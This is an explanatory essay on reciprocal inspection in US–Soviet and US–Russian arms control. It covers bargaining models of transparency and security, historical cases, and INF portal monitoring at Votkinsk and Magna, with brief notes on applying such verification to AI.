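# Reciprocal inspection in bilateral arms control and its limits when sites are unequal

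## What reciprocal inspection is

Reciprocal inspection is an arms control arrangement in which each of two states lets the other inspect its facilities in exchange for the same right. The facilities have mostly been missile bases, submarine ports, bomber airfields and missile plants. On each visit, the state that sends the team is the inspecting party and the state that receives it is the inspected party. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later the United States and Russia, took the practice furthest, using it to check limits on their nuclear forces. Their last treaty with inspections expired in February 2026.

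Inspectors under these treaties mostly counted missiles, launchers and bombers, and seldom dealt with nuclear warheads directly. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the negotiators' chief aim, which was to prevent a surprise attack that would disarm one side before it could retaliate. Warheads in storage cannot be used in such an attack, so the treaties limited delivery vehicles and covered warheads only through counting rules.

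### Other ways of checking a rival

A state can learn a good deal about its rival without being granted access, by using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which diplomats call national technical means. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal from before the February expiry, lists what satellites can now count: missile silos, mobile launchers in their garrisons, submarines in port and bombers on airfields. Under the proposal, the state being observed would also help, for example by opening silo doors while a satellite passes overhead or uncovering the re-entry vehicles (the cones on top of a missile that carry its warheads). Even then, the Federation of American Scientists concedes, a satellite could count the cones but could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, so the count would give only an upper limit. An inspector standing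 beside the missile can do somewhat better, because the two sides can agree on instruments and procedures for use at close range.

In practice, states have used both methods together. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew on an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses in which states promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and seven that forbid concealment. All seventeen are in bilateral treaties. A state can monitor a rival from outside without permission, but this works better when the rival has agreed not to conceal its launchers.

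Inspection can also be one-sided. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to admit inspectors to its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes, but gave it no right to send inspectors in return. Iraq was under pressure from defeat and sanctions instead of gaining access in exchange, and it had every reason to concede as little as it could. One-sided inspection can also be voluntary. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, granted inspectors access "any time, anywhere" so that they could reconstruct what it had built. We can learn little from either case about inspection between two armed rivals, each of which can refuse.

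The remaining alternative is inspection by an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. A state that opens a reactor to the agency receives its findings about other states in return, but cannot send its own inspectors to a rival's reactor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Their explanation is that two states can manage mutual visits but a hundred would find them very hard to coordinate, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The percentages appear to count mechanisms rather than treaties, so one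 elaborate treaty counts for more than several simple ones, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it. Secrecy probably matters too, because the IAEA's system developed around civil industry, which Mayhew and colleagues describe as less sensitive than the military sites that bilateral treaties opened.

### One inspection from start to finish

Details vary from treaty to treaty, but the sequence of a reciprocal inspection has stayed much the same since the late 1980s.

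Reciprocal inspection begins with each side giving the other a declaration of the number, type and location of the weapons and equipment that the treaty limits. Facilities listed in the declaration are declared sites, and any that the party leaves out are undeclared sites. The parties renew the data at regular intervals and notify each other of changes in between. Mayhew and colleagues describe the underlying idea as a lifecycle principle, in which the parties track each item from the day it enters the accounts until its owner destroys or converts it. Inspectors check a sample of the entries, which is closer to auditing than to detective work. Because these checks depend on accurate initial figures, the inspecting party first makes baseline visits, soon after the treaty takes effect, to compare those figures with what is at the sites.

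Routine visits follow, up to a quota, which is the agreed maximum number of inspections that a party may carry out, or must accept, in a period. The inspecting party gives short notice, typically a day or so, before its team arrives at an agreed airport. The inspectors name the declared site they have chosen only after landing, and from then on the inspected party must stop moving the relevant items out of it. Much of the deterrent effect comes from this order of events, because a state that does not know which base the team will pick has to keep accurate records at all of them, including the many that nobody will visit that year.

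Officers of the inspected party meet the inspection team, check its equipment for hidden sensors, take it to the site and stay with it throughout. These escorts must show the inspectors what the treaty entitles them to see while keeping them from seeing anything else. Negotiators settle that boundary in advance through managed access, which allows entry under limits such as covered equipment or closed rooms.

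Inspectors count the items at the site and compare the total with the declaration. Depending on the treaty, they may also measure a missile's length and diameter, look into containers large enough to hold a forbidden item, or hold a radiation detector against an object that the host says is not nuclear. Where a measurement would reveal a secret, the parties can put an information barrier between the instrument and the inspector, so that the inspector sees only an agreed answer such as yes or no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system for plutonium between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, but ended the project without settling how inspectors could confirm that the equipment was genuine.

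Before the inspectors leave, their team leader and the host's chief escort sign a report. It records what the team saw, any discrepancy or disagreement, and the host's comments, but leaves the two governments to judge compliance. They take unresolved questions to a standing commission of both parties, which meets in private. The commission has no judge and neither side can outvote the other, so it can clear up a misunderstanding far more easily than it can settle an accusation. Mayhew and colleagues partly blame the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 on the parties' failure to make full use of that treaty's commission. They advise raising doubts early and in confidence, since disputes tend to become harder to resolve once they are public.

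Some forms of inspection fall outside this cycle. Parties schedule visits in advance to watch a weapon being destroyed. Under portal monitoring, inspectors live near a plant and continuously watch what leaves its gates, without entering the plant. In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a place where no limited item should be, and so reach the undeclared sites that an audit of declarations would miss. Mayhew and colleagues consider none of these methods sufficient alone, which seems right, because routine visits cannot find a hidden factory and satellite images can show where it is but not what is inside.

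### Three kinds of asymmetry

Treaties of this type give both parties the same inspection rights, but how much each party exposes by granting them depends on what the two states own.

Size is the easiest difference to see. Suppose one state has ten missile bases, its rival has forty, and each may make ten visits a year. In a year, the rival can visit every base in the smaller state, while the smaller state can visit only a quarter of its rival's. Both host ten inspection teams, so the burden of hosting is equal, but the coverage differs by a factor of four.

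Even if two states have one plant each, one plant may be more sensitive than the other. For example, one might assemble only the missile that the treaty limits, while the other assembles a similar missile in one hall and a secret reconnaissance satellite in the next. An inspection team that walked the same distance with the same instruments at both plants could learn far more at the second.

An asymmetry of access exists when one government can admit inspectors more readily than the other. A ministry that owns its missile plants can order them to admit inspectors, while a government that buys missiles from a private company may first need the consent of the owner or a court. Access can also depend on allies, and the INF Treaty required each party to conclude agreements with the countries where its missiles were based.

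These differences do not by themselves make an exchange unfair. A state that reveals more may also learn more, or may win a concession elsewhere in the treaty. The differences can also offset each other, as when the state with fewer sites has less to hide at each. But identical clauses do not guarantee a fair exchange, and negotiators have had to deal with this problem from the beginning.

### From the first proposals to 2026

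The idea of inspection is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". Two months later, a panel of American consultants warned that inspectors could not do the job if governments otherwise remained free to exploit atomic energy. UN talks on where inspectors might go and what they might measure dragged on until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

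For decades Soviet leaders treated foreign inspectors as spies. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two countries open their airspace to each other's reconnaissance aircraft, Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the offer as an espionage scheme. The objection was self-serving, but it had some substance. American newspapers, maps and budget hearings already gave Moscow much of the information an inspector would have gathered, while Washington knew little about the Soviet interior, so the Americans would have learned more from an equal exchange of visits. In the test-ban talks that ended in 1963, the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections and settled for a partial ban that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. The agreements of the 1970s also relied on monitoring from outside.

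The change came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed the INF Treaty with President Reagan on 8 December 1987. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. According to *INF Treaty*, a reference page from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), it introduced extensive data exchange and on-site inspection for the first time and became the example for later treaties.

| Agreement | Dates | How the parties checked it |
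|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | in force 1963 | national technical means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I | signed 1972 | national technical means |
| SALT II | signed 1979, never ratified | national technical means |
| INF Treaty | in force 1988, ended 2019 | data exchange, national technical means, and inspections until 2001 |
| START I | signed 1991, in force 1994, ended 2009 | data exchange, inspections, continuous monitoring, national technical means |
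| SORT | signed 2002 | no provisions of its own; the parties leaned on START I |
| New START | signed 2010, expired 2026 | data exchange, notifications, a simpler set of inspections, national technical means |

START I, with a 74-page inspection protocol, remains the most detailed of these regimes, and New START later scaled it back. START II, signed in 1993, had inspection provisions but never took effect. Inspections under New START stopped years before the treaty ended. The pandemic halted them in 2020 and, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, which left each side largely dependent on its own intelligence.

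Nothing has replaced New START. According to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, its expiry on 5 February 2026 left Moscow and Washington without a formal arms control treaty, a tacit understanding or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements survive, including one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, but they are meant to prevent misunderstandings and do not limit arsenals. President Putin had offered to keep to New START's central limits for the time being. President Trump rejected the offer, as Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts, and his secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that would include China. Putin's offer would have preserved the limits, but there was no sign that it would have brought back inspections.

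The most recent opening came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). A day later the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of a formal dialogue on arms control, either with Washington alone or among the three (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). The near-term measures that analysts now discuss are therefore modest. *From declaration to feasibility* (European Council on Foreign Relations) suggests that the three states begin by warning one another of missile launches, which would require no visits.

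China resists joining an arms control treaty with the United States and Russia on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Trump told Fox News on the morning of the summit that when he asks the Chinese to stop building weapons, they ask whether he would cut 2,000 American ones. This dispute is about limits, and inspection has not yet come up, but any inspection scheme would face the same disparity.

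### Terms for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined the record of past treaties to ask how inspectors might check an agreement on artificial intelligence, a field with its own vocabulary. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. A data centre is a building or campus that houses thousands or hundreds of thousands of these chips, together with their power supply and cooling. In a training run, the chips process a large body of data and gradually adjust the numbers inside a model until its output improves, which takes weeks or months for the largest models. A trained model consists of these numbers, called model weights, so anyone who copies them has the model. A big data centre is about as hard to hide as a missile plant, and satellites can watch its construction. The weights it produces may fit on a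 handful of storage drives, and a thief can copy them while leaving the original in place.

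## Why a state lets its rival's inspectors in

Two rivals that arm against each other often end up with the same balance of power, but more weapons and less money. Both would be better off if they agreed to keep that balance without the spending, yet such agreements are uncommon. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state that means to comply can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect. In their account, states hold back because inspectors also learn things that could help their own side in a war or an arms race. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive (the transparency requirement) but not so much that the inspected state becomes unsafe (the security requirement). Coe and Vaynman use a bargaining model to work out when a deal can satisfy both.

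### The bargaining model

The basic model has two states, A and B. Only B can arm, and A may monitor it. In each period they divide something both want, such as territory or influence, with a total value of 1. Both care somewhat less about later periods than about the present one. B starts out closed to inspection.

A moves first, and either takes a costly action or offers B a share. The action may be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up, which Coe and Vaynman treat alike because all are expensive ways for A to preserve its relative power. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring and then whether to accept. If B rejects the offer, conflict follows. If B accepts, it secretly chooses whether to invest in new weapons. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once and has to offer better terms from then on. If it fails, A may or may not notice, and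 B can try again in the next period. Monitoring makes A more likely to notice a failed attempt.

Without a deal, B stays closed and invests in arms whenever it can, while A either tolerates this or responds with conflict or arms of its own. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that B stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict, not to hide its build-up, which A already assumes.

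Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A offers more generous terms in return. If A can monitor B well enough from outside, they don't need inspectors. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, and the deal must then meet two conditions.

The transparency requirement concerns secret cheating. An attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which serves as the measure of how open B is. A payoff in the next period counts for δ times as much as the same payoff today. Let N be what B can expect once it is newly armed, and P what it can expect if A catches and punishes it. The surplus, S, is the total value available minus what the two states would get between them if the deal collapsed. B has no reason to cheat in secret if

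δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation, the expected gain from new weapons minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the loss B expects from trying. A can reward compliance with at most S, because if it had to give more, it would do better to drop the deal. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, since A then learns of it, or if the attempt fails and A notices. More openness raises τ and therefore the expected loss, so there is a lowest level of openness at which cheating stops being worthwhile.

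As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.9, so everything the two states can ever divide is worth 10. An attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten, N is 7 and P is 3. If A would get 6.47 without a deal, the surplus is 0.53. B's temptation is 0.26, so the inequality holds once τ reaches about 0.5, which means A needs only about an even chance, in each period, of catching a failed attempt.

The security requirement deals with open breaches. B could send the inspectors home and then arm, and A could attack or build up its forces while B's secrets lie exposed. Let C be what A can expect from a conflict that it starts while B is open, and Q what B can expect if it closes its doors, tries to arm and fails the first time. The requirement is

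1 + δC − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)Q] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 on the left is the value of the present period, which the states have already divided. The remaining terms add what A could gain by exploiting B's openness to what B could gain by closing and arming. If the sum exceeds the total value on the right, no division can keep both states in the deal. C rises as B reveals more, so there is also a limit to how open B can be before a deal becomes impossible. With the numbers above, and Q also equal to 3, C must stay below about 6.7. That is only slightly more than the 6.47 A would get without a deal, so a deal is possible only if B reveals very little of military use.

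The two tests interact, because A might punish secret cheating by attacking while B is still open, which changes P and S in the first inequality. Even so, a deal with inspections is possible if the least openness that reassures A is no greater than the most that B can safely allow. If inspectors could learn nothing of military value, B could admit as many as A wanted at no risk, so some level of inspection would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

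Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that inspections cost nothing and that A never mistakes innocent activity for cheating. They defend these simplifications by arguing that real inspection budgets are tiny compared with the cost of an arms race and that occasional false alarms would not change the result much. The model also assumes that each state knows every quantity in the game, including how much damage inspection would do to the other. This assumption is harder to defend, and their own evidence from Iraq counts against it.

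### When both states arm and inspect

The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and can both open up, which is the situation under reciprocal inspection. One surplus now has to keep two potential cheats honest. If both stay closed and rely on their own intelligence, Coe and Vaynman show that a deal requires δS to be at least as large as the sum, over the two states, of

[δλ(N − P) − k] / [λ + τ(1 − λ)]

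Each state has its own values of k, λ, τ, N and P. A state that is strongly tempted to cheat, or hard to monitor, uses up more of the surplus and leaves less to reward the other state.

A state will accept mutual inspection only if complying is worth at least as much to it as its best alternative. It could arm in secret while still admitting inspectors, bar them and attack while its rival still admits them, or bar them and return to the arms race. A deal is possible only if the two states' best alternatives are together worth no more than the total they have to divide. If inspection reveals too much about either state, there is no deal, even if the other has nothing to fear from inspection.

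The solution is a pair of levels, one for each state, and they need not be equal. As an illustration, suppose that A must see B at a level of 0.5 or more, and that B can tolerate up to 0.6. B must see A at 0.3 or more, and A can tolerate up to 0.4. No single level suits both. At 0.5, B would see more of A than A can bear, and at 0.4, A would see too little of B. But if A sees B at 0.55 and B sees A at 0.35, all four conditions hold. Insisting on equal exposure would destroy a deal that both states want. (In the full model the ranges are not quite independent, since opening A wider can improve B's prospects in an attack and so make B harder to satisfy.)

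Whether equal inspection rights produce the right levels of openness depends on how many sites each state has. The share of sites visited in a year is a rough measure of openness. If A has 20 sites and B has 12, a quota of seven visits each lets A see 58% of B's sites and B see 35% of A's, which falls within both ranges. If the site counts are reversed, A needs at least ten visits to see half of B's sites, and an equal quota would then let B see 83% of A's. The two states would have to agree on unequal quotas or find some other way to limit what B's inspectors learn.

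### Evidence from three arms races

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory by examining records of what officials thought about inspection in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to fear for the regime. The security organisation that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme. A thorough search would have shown how to reach him at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss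 the danger, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites connected with his security.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Because these inspections were one-sided, the case can test only the security requirement, but it is persuasive on that point. A state also badly misjudged how much its rival feared inspection, which cannot happen in the model.

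Between the wars, the naval powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because conscription could expand an army quickly and a factory for commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that inspectors could check such forces. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain resisted them, partly because inspectors would have found how low its stocks had run. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that inspections would reveal its defences in the Philippines to Japan.

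Coe and Vaynman compare pairs of Cold War negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors too. By SALT I in 1972, each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, so they limited those instead of the missiles inside them and needed no inspectors. Better satellites are probably only part of the explanation. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. And by the early 1970s military missiles sat in silos and were much easier to tell from civilian space rockets.

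The INF negotiations allow a closer comparison because both rounds covered the same weapons. Missiles on mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites, so both sides accepted that a ban would need inspectors. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union feared that this would expose missiles the treaty would not ban, and American agencies came to fear that it would expose their own stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the two sides agreed to inspections of declared sites and portal monitoring of one plant in each country, Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. American engineers devised a sensor for Votkinsk that could identify a banned missile while revealing little about a permitted one.

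Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would do less harm than they had thought. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political members outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the Soviets had resisted inspections mainly to hide such weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman conclude that an agreement became possible because both sides now saw inspection as less dangerous. The causation could also run the other way, since a leader who already wants a treaty has good reason to decide that its inspections are harmless.

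The three cases are good evidence that fear of exposure has blocked agreements, but weaker evidence of how often it has done so. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't show how much of that spending safer inspections would have saved. Soviet motives are also hard to establish, because few internal discussions are available and public complaints about espionage were useful propaganda.

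### What makes inspection more revealing

How much an inspection reveals depends on what inspectors have to check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors can check the first at reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow. To check the second, they would need access to many military bases, because weapons work is small and quick, and a state can pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman see the same pattern in the nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

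An open country also gives away less to inspectors, as the dispute over Eisenhower's 1955 proposal showed, and so does a country where civilian companies rather than the army own the relevant sites. In 1951 the CIA estimated that under mutual inspection the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, while the United States would learn relatively more about general conditions in a closed country (quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix).

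Political scientists have identified two properties of a technology that affect these risks. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When a technology is highly integrated, inspectors checking one application are likely to learn about others.

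| Military use easy to distinguish? | Highly integrated? | Example | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Long-range missiles from the early 1970s | Limits checked by satellite, and later by inspectors too |
| No | No | Production of nuclear material | Civilian production under intrusive inspection |
| Yes | Yes | Large warships between the wars | Limits without inspections |
| No | Yes | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | No limits, despite three rounds of talks |

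Anti-satellite weapons were hard to limit because a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspectors might have settled the matter, but by then both armed forces relied on satellites for many other purposes, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspectors gathered could create "an unacceptable risk". AI poses the same two problems, since military and civilian systems can run on the same chips and both armies and companies are adopting AI for many purposes.

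New monitoring technology can make arms control agreements easier or harder to reach. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) separates three effects. If the technology improves what a state can see from outside, it makes agreements easier, because the treaty then exposes nothing new. If it helps a state hide violations, inspectors need more access and agreements become harder. The third effect concerns what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the inspected party's ability to limit what a tool collects and confirm that the limit holds. A fixed camera allows more of this control than a human inspector. Both sides can agree on the camera's resolution and field of view, but a host who chooses an inspector's route still cannot stop the inspector from looking around or remembering what is there. Hosts have reason to worry, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely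 included an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

By these criteria, Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely. She is more doubtful about using drones and AI in inspections. A drone can leave its approved route, and the inspecting party could prove that its software prevents this only by revealing how the software works. AI can combine details that look harmless on their own, so the host no longer knows what it needs to hide. Vaynman was writing in 2021 and also described AI systems as brittle. They have improved greatly since then, which makes them more useful for verification but also gives hosts more to worry about. She suggests that rivals develop inspection tools together, so that each understands what the tools can collect.

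### Access in return for access

Under reciprocal inspection, a state must be ready to grant the same access it demands, which restrains its demands before anyone signs. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator of the INF Treaty, wrote that the United States "had to accept the same monitoring regime" it wanted for the Soviet Union. American critics called the plan for inspections at any time and place the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. A similar argument arose in 1984 over a draft chemical weapons treaty. Defense Department officials wanted unimpeded access to every government-owned facility, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected to proposing anything the United States could not itself accept.

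This restraint depends on each side believing that the other might agree. Coe and Vaynman report that for much of the Cold War, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that would have been unsafe in the United States, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. In 1987 Soviet negotiators offered to let inspectors inside missile plants, while the American proposal would have let them only as far as the gates. Some of the Soviet offers may also have been bluffs, but the United States now had to decide how many Soviet inspectors it wanted in its own factories.

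Once a treaty is in force, each party can also use access to enforce it. If one party turns inspectors away, the other can do the same without waiting for a court or a vote. In the two-sided model, the deal ends for both states if either closes its sites to inspectors. Real governments have milder options, such as refusing one visit for each visit they are refused, which punish the offender while keeping the rest of the treaty in force.

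The threat of losing access is a weak deterrent when the offender does not need that access. Satellites or a free press may already supply most of what its inspectors would find. Its inspectors may also have learned the layout of the other side's bases on earlier visits, and they would keep that knowledge after being shut out. A state that has decided to abandon the treaty, or that expects to finish a secret weapon soon, has even less to lose. Retaliation is also risky for the state that retaliates, because a rival that can no longer check that state's forces may start to arm as a precaution.

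Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. That June, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped notifying Russia about the status and location of American missiles and launchers. Russia had already given up its own inspections by then, and the American measures did not bring them back.

Asymmetry makes such threats less even, because identical rights to withdraw access can give two states very different leverage. In the illustration above, A needs to see more of B than B needs to see of A. If B also has good satellites, it may hardly need its inspectors, while A cannot do without its own.

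### Argentina and Brazil

States can reduce the danger of exposure by having a third party carry out the inspections and report only whether each state has complied. Coe and Vaynman caution that this works only if both states trust the third party and believe that their rival has not infiltrated it. Argentina and Brazil combined this approach with direct reciprocity. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in which inspectors from each country inspect the other's facilities.

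Both countries had developed uranium enrichment outside full international inspection, and each had reason to wonder what the other intended. They also objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. Mutual inspection offered reassurance on equal terms. In the model's terms, the transparency requirement was moderate, since neither had a bomb and enrichment plants are few and hard to move. The security requirement was easy to meet, because war was unlikely and a visit to a nuclear plant revealed little about conventional forces. A wide range of inspection levels was probably acceptable.

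Brazil's centrifuge plant at Resende was the more difficult site. The Brazilian navy had developed the centrifuges, and Brazil hid them behind panels to keep their design secret. ABACC's inspectors checked the uranium entering and leaving the plant without seeing the machines. In 2004 the IAEA, which also inspects the plant under an agreement with both countries and ABACC, asked to see more. Brazil eventually gave the IAEA's inspectors a better view of the pipes and connections but kept the centrifuges hidden. The two countries thus kept equal rights of inspection while Brazil protected its centrifuge design.

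The case supports the theory but is a fairly easy test of it. The two governments had been improving their relations for years before they created the agency, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants. By the time regular inspections began, neither country was preparing for war with the other.

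## Matching two unlike factories: Votkinsk and Magna

Argentina and Brazil opened similar plants to each other, but reciprocal inspection was harder to arrange between the United States and the Soviet Union under the INF Treaty because their missile industries differed in size, ownership and what they were still making. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them by May 1991. It gave both parties the same inspection rights for up to 13 years (Reagan Library, 1987).

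Besides baseline visits, the treaty provided for elimination inspections, in which teams watched the host destroy its missiles, and closeout inspections, in which they confirmed that missile work had ended at a site. Each party could also make quota visits to current and former bases, 20 a year at first, then 15, and finally 10. Once a team of up to 10 inspectors had named its site, the host had an hour to stop missiles from leaving and nine hours to take the team there. The inspectors then had 24 hours to look into any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. The treaty did not allow these visits at missile factories, for which it provided only portal monitoring, at one plant in each country.

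The following totals, up to June 1994, come from *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that ran the inspections.

| Type | American inspections of Soviet or former Soviet sites | Soviet or Russian inspections of American sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Quota | 105 | 105 |
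| Continuous monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

The same status report also gives much lower totals of 452 inspections made and 270 foreign teams escorted. These exclude continuous monitoring, without which the table's totals are 459 and 275. The remaining differences of seven and five probably arise because the agency took the lower count some months earlier. The report is marked as revised in May 1996, but the lower count must end before then, since quota visits alone would have added almost 30 on each side by that date. It is less clear what the continuous-monitoring entries count, because inspectors were always present at the factory gates. The entries average about four a month at each site and may record changes of staff.

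Each side made 105 quota visits, all the treaty allowed by that date. The Americans made more visits of the other kinds because they had more to check. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*, the Americans had 133 Soviet sites to visit in the first round, while the Soviets had 26 in the United States and Western Europe.

### Two missiles that looked alike

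The Americans were most concerned about the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, a mobile missile that the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the On-Site Inspection Agency's history, explains how hard it was to tell them apart. Their first stages were similar, and they left the plant in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister to be sure that it didn't hold an SS-20.

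Soviet negotiators had declared that they would keep building the SS-25, and the treaty allowed this. Each party could produce a permitted missile with one stage that outwardly resembled a stage of a banned missile, provided the two stages were not interchangeable. In return, the other party could monitor the gates of any factory that assembled such a missile. Another clause covered long-range mobile missiles already at their bases. Six times a year, each party could ask the other to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at one base within six hours and leave the missiles in view of satellites. Both clauses applied equally to the two states, but only the Soviet Union had missiles of either kind.

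The factory rule alone would have sent American inspectors to Votkinsk but no Soviet inspectors to the United States. The negotiators therefore added that if one party assembled no look-alike missile, the other could monitor a former missile plant that both sides agreed on. The agreed plant was Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 until June 1987, six months before the signing. According to the agency's history, the United States offered the plant for "reasons of reciprocity".

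The offer had to be genuine because the Americans were the ones who wanted portal monitoring. The National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* notes that they had particularly insisted on it. "They thought we were just bluffing," a senior American official said of the Soviet negotiators in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included*. He said the Soviets expected the United States to drop its demand rather than admit Soviet inspectors to American plants, and gave in when it did not.

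The newspaper expected the Soviet inspectors to go to a Martin Marietta plant in Orlando, Florida. Even the official history has the United States designating Magna in one passage and the Soviet Union choosing it in another. Both accounts may be partly right, because the treaty required the two countries to agree on the site. There was much less choice on the Soviet side because the SS-25 was being produced at Votkinsk.

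### What the inspectors could do at the gates

Each party could station up to 30 inspectors outside the other's plant, day and night, for 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter. The host had to send all large vehicles out through a single portal, which could have at most one road and one railway line. The host could keep up to two other exits, which the inspectors fitted with sensors. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

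The host announced any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage, and declared whether there was a missile inside. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, and had to let it go if it was too small or too light. If a vehicle was large enough but the host had declared no missile, they could look inside, and the host had to prove that any big container did not hold one. If the host had declared a missile, inspectors could measure the canister from outside and use an imaging device to see the dimensions of what it held. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look at the missile itself.

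Eight openings would have been a fairly weak check on their own. Suppose, as an invented example, that the plant shipped 50 missiles in a year and that five were SS-20s in SS-25 canisters. Eight random openings would have about a 60% chance of exposing at least one. With only one SS-20 among the 50, the chance would fall to 16%. This might still deter a government that dreaded being caught, but scanning every canister by machine would rely far less on luck.

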